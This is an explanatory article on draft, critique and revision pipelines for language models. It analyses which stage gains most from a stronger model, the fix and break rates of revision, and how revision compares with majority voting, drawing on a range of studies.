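# Which stage needs the strongest model? Drafting, critique and revision in language-model pipelines

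## What is a draft, critique and revision pipeline, and what counts as a stronger model?

A draft, critique and revision pipeline uses language models to produce an answer in several steps. One call to a model (a single request that sends text and gets text back) produces a draft, another criticizes the draft, and a last call writes a new answer using both the draft and the criticism. Researchers usually call this self-refinement, and many software agents, programs in which a model acts over a long series of steps, contain some version of the loop. Each call can use a different model. Companies that sell access to models offer several at very different prices, so anyone who builds such a pipeline has to decide which calls should use the expensive one.

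### The three steps

Yang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines*, write the procedure as three functions. With x for the task, and with their notation slightly adapted:

- draft: y₀ = G(x)
- critique: f = C(x, y₀)
- revision: y₁ = R(x, y₀, f)

G is the drafter, C the critic and R the reviser, though most papers call G the generator and R the refiner. Each is a model together with an instruction. The drafter receives a description of the task with worked examples and returns an answer. The critic receives the same description plus the draft and returns a critique, f, which names errors and proposes remedies in prose without changing the draft. The reviser receives the description, the draft and f, and writes a complete new answer. Nothing else passes between the calls, so the reviser doesn't receive any reasoning the critic produces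 before writing f.

One task in that study is to plan a day of meetings in San Francisco. In one instance, the traveller starts in the Castro at 9:00. Ronald is in Chinatown from 9:30 to 11:30 and needs a 75-minute meeting, and Nancy is at Nob Hill from 11:15 to 12:00 and needs a 30-minute one. The draft scheduled Ronald for 9:30–10:30 and Nancy for 10:50–11:20. A very small critic, with 0.6 billion parameters, correctly flagged that Ronald's meeting lasts only 60 minutes but missed the other error. A critic about fifty times larger also flagged that Nancy's meeting starts before she is available.

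A good revision would give Ronald 9:30–10:45 and Nancy 11:15–11:45. If the reviser only lengthened Ronald's meeting, the plan would leave five minutes for a trip that had twenty in the draft, and Nancy's meeting would still start too early. The benchmark counts a plan as correct only if it meets every constraint, so this partial fix would score zero, the same as the draft.

The notation also covers pipelines with a part missing. Without f, the reviser works from x and y₀ alone. Comparing that version with the full one is an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one part of a system to measure what that part contributes. This comparison is needed to tell whether a gain comes from the critique or just from a second attempt. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) reports such an ablation on a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the model solved 58.0%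 with an explicit critique step and 55.6% without it, a difference of 12 problems. The critique helped in most, but not all, of the settings tested.

### Self-Refine

The common form of the procedure goes back to *SELF-REFINE* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), which used one model in all three roles and changed only the prompt. Each prompt contained a few worked examples. The examples of feedback were meant to be specific, identifying a phrase or line, and actionable, proposing a change. In one illustration, the draft is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop. The feedback is that the loop is slow and could be replaced with the formula n(n+1)/2, which the revision uses.

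After each revision, the model criticises the new version, and the next revision prompt includes all the drafts and critiques so far so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake. The loop ends after a fixed number of rounds or when the feedback contains a stop signal, such as a high enough score. In the experiments it ran for at most four rounds. Each further round adds two calls, and the prompt gets longer every time.

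Madaan and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks and reported an average gain of about 20 percentage points over a single call. All three models are now long out of date, so the figure is of historical interest, and it averages different kinds of measure. The largest gain, 49.2 points for GPT-4 on dialogue replies, is the difference between how often judges preferred the refined reply (74.6%) and the original (25.4%) in head-to-head comparisons. Gains were 3.6 to 8.7 points on code optimisation, which was scored automatically, and 0 to 0.2 points on mathematics, where the critic rarely noticed errors. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the mathematics problems was that everything looked good.

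In their ablation, the effect of feedback also varied by task. On code optimisation, ChatGPT scored 27.5 with specific feedback, 26.0 with generic feedback ("improve the efficiency of the code") and 24.8 with none. On sentiment reversal, the corresponding scores were 43.2, 31.2 and 0. Critique was therefore essential for reversing sentiment but added little to code optimisation, even though the same model handled every stage of both tasks.

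### Revising for a user and revising for a training set

Self-Refine revises an answer before the user sees it and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Developers can also use the same three calls to produce training text. A model drafts, criticises and revises many answers, and developers then train a model on the revisions, as Anthropic did in Constitutional AI (2022).

When the pipeline runs at query time, every query needs at least three model calls, and the user waits for all of them. A developer who uses the pipeline to make training data pays for those calls once, can discard bad revisions before training starts, and ends up with a model that answers in a single call. This makes an expensive reviser easier to justify. But a systematic fault in the training text can affect everything the new model writes, whereas a bad revision at query time affects only one answer.

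Revision can also be used to build evaluation data. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), a model improves sample responses using experts' comments, and the improved responses then serve, alongside a scoring rubric, as examples of good work. The prompt includes an instruction to check whether a suggested feature is already present before adding it, which is a small guard against unnecessary revision. A result about one use of revision may not apply to another. Below, "revision" means revision at run time unless the text states otherwise.

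### What counts as a stronger model

Here, a model's strength means how well it does the task alone, with no other model drafting for it or checking its work. Strength therefore depends on the task as well as the model, and it has to be measured. Designers often lack that measurement and instead go by parameter count, price tier or reasoning effort, which can rank the same models differently.

Parameter count, the number of learned weights in a model, is a fair guide to strength within one family and generation of models. Yang and colleagues rely on it, using Qwen3 models in six sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models in four sizes from 1 to 27 billion. It is of little help with commercial models whose developers don't disclose their sizes, a limitation Madaan and colleagues noted for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This is one reason controlled experiments on size use models with public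 weights.

A model's price tier is the product line it belongs to. Anthropic, for example, sells Opus as a top tier and Haiku as a small, cheap one. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (Bagherieh, Appiah Balaji and colleagues, 2026) tested several models in the same robot-control software. Opus 5.5 succeeded in 82.8% of episodes, Haiku 5.5 in 51.6% and the older Opus 4.5 in 35.2%, so the newer, cheap model beat the older, expensive one by 16 percentage points. Moving a robot arm is very different from revising text, so these figures do not transfer to revision, but they show that a tier label is not a measure of strength.

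A model with a lower listed price can cost more to run. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models on nine tasks, and in 55 of the 252 pairwise comparisons (21.8%) the model with the lower listed price cost more. Gemini 3 Flash had a listed price of $3.50, against $15.75 for GPT-5.2 (input and output price per million tokens added together; a token is a word or a piece of one), yet the same workload cost $643 on Gemini 3 Flash and $527 on GPT-5.2. The main cause was thinking tokens, the reasoning text a model produces before its answer, which the provider bills as output.

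Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much of this text a model produces. Sun, Kwon and colleagues varied the setting for eight models in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026). The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of these models on AIME 2026, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. Each model attempted each problem ten times per setting.

| Model | Reasoning off | Low effort | Highest effort tested |
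|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 55.3 | 96.7 | 99.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.7 | 72.3 | 97.3 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 7.3 | 89.7 | 97.0 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 25.3 | 75.7 | 96.7 |

Claude Sonnet 5 is far ahead of GPT-5.6-sol with reasoning off but far behind it at low effort. GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.6-terra also swap places, but that reversal is less certain because their 95% intervals overlap at low effort. At the highest setting, all four models are within three points of each other, so an experiment on a task like this could hardly detect which model was used at which stage.

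Raising the effort setting does not reliably make a model stronger either. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 at "high" and 73 at "extra high". Each task ran only once per setting, and when Sun and colleagues checked with repeated runs, they found that such reversals occur about as often as chance would produce them. The drop may therefore mean nothing, but the result is still not evidence of a gain. Setting names also mean different things at different providers, and Moon (2026) adds in *The Price of Thinking* that leaving the setting out is itself a choice whose effect depends on the model. A pipeline designer is therefore choosing a model at a particular setting, since the name "GPT-5.6-sol" alone does not identify a strength.

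### Uniform and uneven allocation

Allocation is the assignment of a particular model to each stage. Uniform allocation puts the same model everywhere, as Self-Refine does. Uneven allocation mixes them, and Yang and colleagues write P(32B, 0.6B, 32B) for a pipeline with a large drafter, a tiny critic and a large reviser. (A cascade, which calls a stronger model only when a cheaper model's answer fails some test, settles a different question.)

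The possible saving depends on how much text each stage reads and writes. Chen and colleagues calculate the cost of a call as the number of input tokens times the input price, plus the number of output tokens times the output price. A pipeline's cost is the sum over its calls. GPT-5.2's listed price was $14 per million output tokens, eight times its input price of $1.75. A critic that reads a long report and returns a paragraph can therefore be cheap even on an expensive model, while a reviser has to write out the whole report again. However, a critic may also generate pages of thinking tokens before it writes its paragraph, which can make it expensive too.

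Six model sizes and three stages allow 216 allocations, only six of which use the same size at every stage. Yang and colleagues kept two stages at the largest model and varied the third, which isolates each stage well and gives 16 different pipelines. To measure what a critique adds, they also varied the drafter, and then the reviser, with the 0.6B critic, so a few of their pipelines had two weak models. Most of the mixed allocations remain untried.

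### Do the stages need different abilities?

Giving some stages a stronger model than others makes sense only if some stages benefit more from it. Yang and colleagues assume they do, citing psychological models of human writing that treat production, evaluation and revision as separate processes. This analogy may not hold for language models, so the assumption is best treated as a hypothesis.

A drafter has to find a schedule that satisfies every constraint at once. A critic can check the constraints one at a time, and can see by subtraction that 9:30 to 10:30 is less than 75 minutes. Finding the fault in a long mathematical argument is much harder, as suggested by the results in Self-Refine, where 94% of the feedback on math problems was approving. The critic's task is therefore easy only where checking is easy. A reviser has to make the correction, follow its consequences (a longer meeting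 with Ronald delays the departure for Nob Hill) and leave the correct parts unchanged.

Some early evidence suggests that a model can have one of these abilities and lack another. Madaan and colleagues tried their loop with Vicuna-13B, a weaker model, which could write drafts but could not reliably produce feedback in the required format. Even when they supplied correct feedback, the model often repeated its draft or invented a conversation. They attribute this to its training on conversations. If they are right, the failure has more to do with following unusual instructions than with revision itself.

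Studies have traced failed revisions to different stages. Madaan and colleagues examined 35 failed refinements by their stronger models and attributed 94% to bad feedback and 6% to a reviser that mishandled good feedback. Yang and colleagues examined 50 cases in which a reviser with 0.6 billion parameters had made a much larger model's draft worse. In 41 of them, the critique was not misleading, and the reviser had damaged parts of the answer that were already right. Both samples are small, and Yang and colleagues chose their most extreme pairing. The findings are also compatible. When every role has a capable model, poor feedback may cause most of the remaining failures, whereas a tiny reviser can ruin a draft whatever the critic writes. The weakest stage would then depend on which models fill the other two.

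The simplest rival explanation is that drafting, critique and revision all depend on one general ability. A stronger model would then help at every stage, and the stages would differ only in how much room for improvement they leave.

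## When does a second pass correct more errors than it introduces?

A reviser may repair wrong drafts, but it may also spoil correct ones, so a pipeline that repairs many errors can still be less accurate than its drafter alone. Whether this happens depends on the drafter's accuracy, the share of wrong drafts the reviser repairs, and the share of correct drafts it spoils.

### Fix rate, break rate and break-even

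Let p be the drafter's accuracy, r the fix rate (the share of wrong drafts that revision makes right) and b the break rate (the share of right drafts that revision makes wrong). A share p(1 − b) of all answers starts right and stays right, and a share (1 − p)r starts wrong and becomes right. Together they give

accuracy after revision = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)r

Subtracting p leaves a change of (1 − p)r − pb, so revision helps only if (1 − p)r exceeds pb, or equivalently if p < r/(r + b).

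Suppose a reviser fixes 30% of wrong drafts and breaks 5% of right ones. If half the drafts are right, revision raises accuracy from 50% to 62.5%. If 90% are right, accuracy falls to 88.5%, because out of 1,000 drafts the reviser fixes 30 of the 100 wrong ones and breaks 45 of the 900 right ones. With these rates, revision improves accuracy only if fewer than about 86% of the drafts (0.30/0.35) are right to begin with.

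If both rates stayed constant, further rounds would move accuracy towards this same point from either side. Over three rounds, a pipeline that starts at 0.50 would go to 0.625, 0.706 and 0.759, and one that starts at 0.90 would go to 0.885, 0.875 and 0.869. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) gives a formula of this form, in which accuracy approaches a fixed limit and the remaining gap shrinks by the same factor every round. Constant rates are a strong assumption, though, because the errors left after the first round are probably the harder ones.

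Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, measured both rates for eleven models by asking each question again with the first answer shown. Their "confidence level" is 1 − b and their "critique score" is r. The table shows four of the models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with break-even points calculated from their rates. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Draft accuracy | Fix rate | Break rate | Break-even | Accuracy after revision |
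|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 71.0 | 44.9 | 8.3 | 84 | 78.1 |
| Deepseek-7B | 61.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 | 58 | 60.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6 | 23.9 | 3.2 | 88 | 92.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.7 | 7.5 | 0.1 | 99 | 95.9 |

GPT-4 Turbo changed a smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones than Llama3-8B did, but it lost accuracy because it started with many more right answers. Qwen2.5-72B changed almost none of its answers, so its accuracy did not fall but barely improved.

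The instruction shifts both the fix rate and the break rate, usually in the same direction. When Yang, Zhang and colleagues told Llama3-8B to look for errors, its fix rate on GSM8K rose from 44.9% to 47.9%, but its break rate rose from 8.3% to 22.3%. By the formula, that turns a gain of seven points into a loss of two. A prompt that stressed confidence lowered both rates. Zhang (2026) also varied the instruction in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, giving 11 models five versions on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy, with the neutral wording lowering it least. Forceful instructions to switch answers added more harmful changes than helpful ones.

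### Intrinsic self-correction and the 2023 results

Intrinsic self-correction is revision by a model without outside information, such as test results or a better model's feedback. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) challenged early reports of large gains from it. The paper pointed out that some of those experiments had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model revised only wrong answers. The break rate b was therefore zero, and any fix rate above zero produced a gain.

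Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. This was done both with and without the correct answers being used to decide when to stop. GPT-3.5 was tested on the full test sets, and GPT-4 on 200 questions from each.

| Model and benchmark | Single answer | With correct answers as stopping signal | Two rounds without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
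| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test, so telling a model that its answer is wrong also eliminates an option. When GPT-3.5 wasn't told whether its answer was wrong, it often replaced a correct answer with another plausible one. Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not reliably judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

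Huang and colleagues also found a flaw in how some studies set up the first attempt. One Self-Refine task asked for text that included 20 to 30 given concepts, but the drafting prompt did not clearly require all of them. The feedback prompt then asked about missing concepts. In a rerun with GPT-3.5, revision raised coverage from 53.0% to 61.1%, but this gain came from an instruction that belonged in the drafting prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement there, the first draft alone reached 81.8%, and revising it lowered coverage to 75.1%.

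The "cannot" in their title is stronger than some of the evidence supports. With the mildest of three review prompts, GPT-4-Turbo fell from 91.5% to 91.0% on 200 GSM8K questions, a difference of one question. The prompt for GPT-3.5 told it to find problems with its answer, which implies that there are some. When Yang, Zhang and colleagues just repeated the question, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 81.3% to 84.0%. The 2023 results still show that revising without new information can introduce more errors than it corrects. They also show that a study that uses correct answers to decide when to stop revising is a poor guide to real pipelines, where those answers aren't available.

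### Conditions for success

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on self-correction in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found no earlier work in which a model succeeded on general tasks with feedback only from a prompted language model. Self-correction did succeed when reliable outside feedback was available, when developers had trained a model for correction on a large scale, and on some tasks unusually well suited to it.

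Outside feedback can serve the same purpose as the stopping rule without cheating. If a program passes a good set of tests, the pipeline can leave it alone, which keeps the break rate close to zero. But feedback doesn't guarantee a high fix rate. In *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark for using software tools under complex constraints, models received detailed feedback on their errors. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.36% of its errors, while OpenAI's o3 corrected only 18.57%. *RefineBench* (2025) compared revision with and without guidance on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, using a checklist to score each problem. Over five turns, most models did not improve significantly when revising on their own, but guided feedback led to large improvements.

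Training can improve both rates together, which prompting rarely does. Yang, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples in which the first answer was sometimes right and sometimes wrong and the target was always the right answer, so the models learned both to keep answers and to change them. (Training a separate critic is another route, covered below.)

Boolean satisfiability (SAT), the problem of finding true/false values that make a logical formula true, is the clearest example of a task suited to a second pass. A solution can be very hard to find, but checking one only requires substituting the values. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on SAT without outside feedback. Self-correction raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.64% to 93.59%, fixing about three quarters of its wrong answers and breaking none of its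 right ones. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's accuracy rose from 97% to 100%.

Results were less clear on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, from which Stav and colleagues used the multiple-choice items. Revision raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 11.0% to 13.5%. They report that it changed 8.5% of all answers from right to wrong, which amounts to 77% of the answers the model had right. It fixed only 12% of the wrong answers, but accuracy still rose because 89% of the drafts were wrong. With so few right answers on a multiple-choice test, many of them were probably guesses, and the second pass may largely have replaced one guess with another.

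Across the sub-tasks of BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning problems, Stav and colleagues found larger gains where answers were easier to verify (rank correlation 0.65) and where the task needed more reasoning (0.54). Other language models rated the sub-tasks on these two properties, so the correlations are only indicative. On Codenames, a word game with no single right clue, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower.

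### Reasoning models and recent benchmarks

Reasoning models often check and correct their work in their thinking tokens, so a further revision might have few errors left to correct. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest comparison, CorrectBench, which applied a range of correction methods to eleven models, four of them classed as reasoning models.

The table gives average changes in percentage points for five of the methods, and their cost in a separate run on 150 MATH problems. With Chain-of-Verification, the model writes and answers checking questions about its draft. With RCI, the model criticises and improves its own answer, as in most of the experiments by Huang and colleagues. Reflexion adds a written reflection before each retry, and RARR searches for outside evidence and edits the draft to fit it.

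| Method | GPQA (science) | GSM8K | MATH | Tokens per problem | Calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer (accuracy) | 18.56 | 86.46 | 75.12 | 791 | 1.0 |
| Chain-of-Verification | +18.85 | +5.77 | +4.18 | 2,019 | 1.0 |
| RCI | +1.42 | +0.54 | −0.20 | 1,780 | 1.2 |
| Reflexion without tools | +0.69 | −18.82 | −10.11 | 1,460 | 3.5 |
| Reflexion with tools | +8.29 | +3.41 | +6.24 | 1,712 | 4.0 |
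| RARR | +18.26 | +2.46 | +7.66 | 533 | 2.0 |

Self-Refine gained 22.13 points on GPQA and 6.65 on MATH, but it was not included in the run that measured token use. Most of the methods in that run used more than twice as many tokens as a single answer.

The large GPQA gains may not reflect better reasoning. GPQA questions normally have four options, and the baseline average is below the 25% expected from random guessing. If the first prompt or the answer extraction was faulty, the second pass may have fixed that fault rather than any reasoning errors. Other figures are also hard to reconcile. RARR makes two calls yet uses fewer tokens than one plain answer, and Reflexion without tools loses ten points on MATH in the main results but gains four in the cost run. Each dataset had only about 100 questions, and the main results have no error bars.

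Tie and colleagues also measured fix and break rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With Chain-of-Verification, the model fixed 40.8% of wrong answers and broke 7.5% of right ones across three datasets. They take this as evidence that the method works, but the formula suggests that its benefit depends on the dataset. Given the model's baseline accuracy on each, the rates imply a gain of about 19 points on GPQA (32% baseline), but only about 0.2 points on AQUA (algebra problems, 81%) and HotpotQA (factual questions, 88%).

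The same arithmetic may explain much of what happens with reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3, which Tie and colleagues class as a reasoning model, stayed close to its baseline on most tasks. They attribute this to correction mechanisms built into the model, but it also started near the top on every dataset and so had few errors to correct.

Zhang's data let the two explanations come apart. He tracked 29 open-weight models, some of them reasoning models, on three benchmarks. Phi-4-reasoning-plus had similar rates on two of them:

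- On Corr2Cause, which asks what causal claims follow from given correlations, it fixed 26.5% and broke 3.4%. Accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.5%.
- On GSM8K it fixed 27.3% and broke 2.5%. Accuracy slipped from 92.5% to 92.2%.

The model could still revise on GSM8K, where it corrected over a quarter of its errors, but its initial accuracy was just above its break-even point of about 91%. The comparison is imperfect because about half of its first reasoning traces on GSM8K hit a length limit before they finished.

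Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of Zhang's 82 combinations of model and task. The largest gain on GSM8K, from 17.4% to 43.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, is doubtful evidence for revision because Tie and colleagues measured the same model at 81.55% on that benchmark. Something in Zhang's setup probably lowered the accuracy of the first answers, which resembles the drafting-prompt problem that Huang and colleagues described.

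Stronger models may also leave errors that are harder to fix, which *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) calls the error depth hypothesis. Calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's mistakes but only 22% of DeepSeek's, which more often lay in how it had set up the problem. GPT-3.5 had corrected 68% of its errors after three rounds, while DeepSeek corrected 20% in the first round and then stopped improving. The pattern doesn't hold in every model family. In the GSM8K results of Yang, Zhang and colleagues, the larger model had a lower fix rate in the Qwen and DeepSeek families but a slightly higher one in the Llama family.

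Very weak models don't gain much either. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) found almost no benefit from self-refinement for Llama3.2-3B and little for models already near the top of a benchmark. Models in the middle gained the most, but their gains were still small relative to the extra tokens used. In self-correction, the drafter is also the reviser, and a model that cannot solve a problem often cannot repair its solution. The weakest drafter therefore doesn't always gain the most, although it would if r and b were fixed properties of a reviser.

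A designer could try to revise only the answers likely to benefit. Zhang trained a gate, a small classifier that uses the first answer to determine whether to revise it. On BoolQ, revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 80.8% to 72.3%, while using the gate raised it to 86.0%. But on Corr2Cause, revision raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's score from 56.1% to 83.7%, and the gate blocked the whole gain. The model may be unable to repair an uncertain answer, so a gate has to predict whether revision will help, which is harder than spotting a likely error. Zhang calls these results exploratory because he could not confirm that the gates had been tested on fully separate data.

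### Spending the same amount on more attempts

Revision may improve on a single answer and still be a worse use of model calls than generating more answers. Three rounds of Self-Refine take seven calls, which could instead produce seven independent answers, with the system returning the most common one. This is called self-consistency, or majority voting. Huang and colleagues compared it on GSM8K with debate, in which copies of GPT-3.5 criticise each other's answers. With nine responses each, debate scored 83.0% and voting 88.2%. *Think More or Read More?* found that reading other copies' answers did not reliably make a copy more accurate, so most of the benefit of debate seems to come from the vote.

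Mirzaei (2026) made a more careful comparison in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, testing Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on 150 questions from each of two mathematics benchmarks. He generated 16 independent solutions to each question and used them to plot voting accuracy against the number of tokens written. He then measured how many tokens each method used, including those in critiques, and compared the method with voting at the same number of tokens.

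No method reliably beat voting in any of the 36 comparisons. In ten, the method did reliably worse, and two of those results held after correcting for the number of tests. In all 18 comparisons where a model inspected its own output, it scored below voting, although these comparisons share questions and models and so are weaker evidence than 18 independent experiments. At 7 billion parameters, Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion that always retried were still 3.6 to 10.1 points behind voting. Mirzaei counted only generated tokens. Counting input tokens too would probably make revision look worse, because its prompts grow with every round.

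*Refining Over Resampling* seems to contradict this. It sampled eight solutions, refined each four times and took a vote. On MATH500, Llama-3.1-8B scored 56.2%, against 49.8% for a plain vote over eight solutions. But each refinement takes three calls, so the refined version needs 104 calls, compared with eight for the plain vote. The paper argues for refinement because extra samples soon become repetitive. On one set of competition problems, 32 solutions contained only about 2.5 distinct lines of reasoning. If voting levels off early, refinement could still do better when both methods use many calls, but testing that would require a plain vote over about a hundred solutions.

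The evidence from comparisons at equal compute is therefore fairly consistent for small models on mathematics, but it does not cover the strongest current models. It also depends on counting matching answers, which is impractical for reports because two reports rarely match word for word. For a report, the comparable alternative to revision is writing several drafts and having a model choose the best one. Mirzaei tested this on mathematics by comparing a model's pick with a vote over the same eight solutions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's pick was 8.0 and 11.3 points worse than the vote on the two benchmarks. At 7 billion parameters, the gaps were 2.0 and 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Choosing therefore improved with model size, while rewriting still trailed voting.

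## Which stage gains most from a stronger model?

Yang and colleagues provide the fullest evidence on this question. With Qwen3 models, the reviser's size mattered most on all five of their tasks. With Gemma 3 models, the drafter's size mattered more on three of the five. The critic's size mattered least in both families, though it still made a difference of eight or nine percentage points on some tasks.

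### Varying one stage at a time

Yang and colleagues call a series of pipelines in which only one stage's model changes a "sweep". They ran drafter, critic and reviser sweeps with Qwen3 32B in the fixed stages, then repeated all three with Qwen3 14B and Qwen3 8B in those stages. Finally, they ran the three sweeps with Gemma 3 models, keeping the 27B model in the fixed stages.

The five tasks call for quite different skills:

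- Meeting Planning is the scheduling task described earlier. The score is the percentage of fully correct plans.
- CNN/DailyMail asks for a summary of a news article. The score is the percentage of the reference highlights that the summary covers.
- ZebraLogic consists of logic puzzles about who lives in which house. The score is the percentage of cells in the solution grid that are right, so a partly correct answer earns partial credit.
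- PIE asks for a faster version of a program. The score is the percentage of programs that are faster and still work.
- CollaboSentGen asks for the missing sentence of a short story, using given keywords. GPT-4 scores how well the sentence fits.

The table gives the range for each stage, the best score in a sweep minus the worst, with the family's largest model in the other two stages. Ranges are in percentage points, except for CollaboSentGen, where they are in points on GPT-4's scale. Because the tasks use different measures, the ranges are best compared within a row.

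| Task | Qwen3 drafter | Qwen3 critic | Qwen3 reviser | Gemma 3 drafter | Gemma 3 critic | Gemma 3 reviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting Planning | 16.0 | 9.0 | 32.0 | 24.0 | 8.0 | 34.0 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 10.0 | 8.0 | 23.4 | 25.1 | 6.3 | 16.8 |
| ZebraLogic | 8.7 | 3.9 | 13.4 | 27.6 | 5.8 | 17.5 |
| PIE | 28.0 | 4.0 | 50.0 | 37.5 | 5.0 | 17.0 |
| CollaboSentGen | 2.8 | 0.6 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 4.4 |

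### Drafter or reviser?

With Qwen3, the reviser's range is 1.5 to 2.3 times the drafter's on every task. With Gemma 3, the drafter's range is larger on summaries, puzzles and code, and on code it is more than twice the reviser's. Yang and colleagues write that the Gemma results closely mirror the Qwen3 ones, but this is true only of the critic, which has the smallest range in every row. Their main conclusion, that the drafter and the reviser both matter a great deal, holds in both families, but only the Qwen3 results would support a rule that the strongest model should always revise.

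A large range for the reviser is not surprising, because the reviser writes the text that is scored. A strong reviser can repair a bad draft or ignore a bad critique, but no later stage can repair a bad revision. The reviser could therefore have the largest range even if drafting, critique and revision all depended on the same general ability.

The same fact limits how much a better drafter can raise final accuracy. By the formula for fix rate r and break rate b, each extra point of draft accuracy adds only 1 − r − b points to final accuracy. With a reviser that fixes 40% of wrong drafts and breaks 5% of right ones, final accuracy would rise by just over half of any gain in draft accuracy. It would rise even less if a strong reviser solved the problem afresh instead of using the draft. Yang and colleagues did not run the control that would detect such re-solving.

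This suggests two explanations for the Gemma results. The 27B Gemma reviser may have repaired less of a weak draft than the 32B Qwen3 reviser did, or the smallest Gemma model may have written much worse drafts. Each drafter's accuracy on its own would help distinguish between these explanations, but the paper does not tabulate it.

A range also depends heavily on the worst model in the sweep, but few designers are choosing between a 0.6B and a 32B reviser. Someone choosing between 14B and 32B needs to know how much that step adds at each stage, and the gain could differ greatly between two stages with the same range. The paper plots scores for the intermediate sizes but tabulates only the ranges and standard deviations.

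Chance also inflates a range. If six pipelines each had a true accuracy of 50% and answered separate random samples of 500 questions, the best would still beat the worst by almost six points on average. Chance should matter less for the real pipelines, because they all worked on the same questions, and those in the critic sweep also worked on the same drafts. But the paper reports no confidence intervals, and critic ranges of four or five points may be partly noise. The largest reviser and drafter ranges are far too big for chance to explain.

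Yang and colleagues say they used 500 examples for both Meeting Planning and PIE, so one answer should count for 0.2 points. Yet all six ranges for Meeting Planning are whole numbers, and the Gemma drafter's range on PIE, 37.5, is not a multiple of 0.2. Either they rounded the scores or they scored fewer examples in some runs. Scoring fewer examples would make chance differences larger.

### What a stronger critic adds

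Yang and colleagues describe performance as highly insensitive to the size of the critic. The figures for PIE and CollaboSentGen support this. But on Meeting Planning with Qwen3, scores vary by 9 points across critics and 16 across drafters, and on news summaries they vary by 8 and 10. A designer who would use a better drafter on those tasks has some reason to consider a better critic too.

They also tested whether a critique is needed by comparing pipelines that had a 0.6B critic with matching pipelines that had none. The table compares the average gain from adding this critic with the gap between the best and worst Qwen3 critics. The gain is averaged twice, once across drafter sizes and once across reviser sizes.

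| Task | Gain from a 0.6B critic, averaged over drafters | Gain from a 0.6B critic, averaged over revisers | Range across critic sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting Planning | 9.7 | 10.3 | 9.0 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 4.6 | 5.2 | 8.0 |
| ZebraLogic | 8.0 | 7.9 | 3.9 |
| PIE | 9.0 | 11.1 | 4.0 |
| CollaboSentGen | 3.7 | 4.0 | 0.6 |

On puzzles, code and stories, having a critique mattered at least twice as much as the size of the model that wrote it. On meeting plans, the two effects were about equal, and on news summaries, the critic's size mattered more. These are averages, so some pipelines may have done worse with the tiny critic than with no critic.

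On CollaboSentGen, adding a 0.6B critic improved results more than replacing the worst drafter with the best. On ZebraLogic, it helped nearly as much as that replacement, although the critic often gave bad advice there. Yang and colleagues hand-scored 50 critiques per task from the 0.6B critic and 50 from the 32B critic, on a scale from 1 (fundamentally wrong) to 5 (correct and complete), and counted scores below 3 as misleading. On ZebraLogic, 36% of the small critic's feedback and 30% of the large critic's was misleading, a difference of three critiques.

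Yang and colleagues conclude that the critique itself helps and that the gain does not come only from extra computation. A 0.6B critic does add very little computation, but the critique may have helped for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. A reviser asked to revise without a critique may rewrite too freely, and any critique might limit what it changes. The wording of the instruction could also be responsible, but readers can't check this because the paper prints the fifteen prompts for its three stages and omits the one for revision without a critique. A useful control would give the reviser a critique written for a different draft. If most of the gain remained, the critic's accuracy would be very unlikely to explain it.

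They offer two reasons why a larger critic adds so little. First, the two critics usually agree on the main fault, and the larger one mostly points out further errors that the smaller one missed. Second, the reviser does not always act on them. A third possibility is that a 32B reviser notices many of the errors without help, in which case the critic's strength would matter more when the reviser is weak.

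*FinLFQA* (2025), a benchmark of long answers to financial questions, provides some evidence for that third possibility. Llama-3.2-3B improved when it revised with feedback from Llama-3.3-70B but got worse when it revised with its own feedback, as did all the other models tested. The 1B model did not benefit even from the 70B model's feedback, so a reviser apparently needs some minimum ability to use a good critique.

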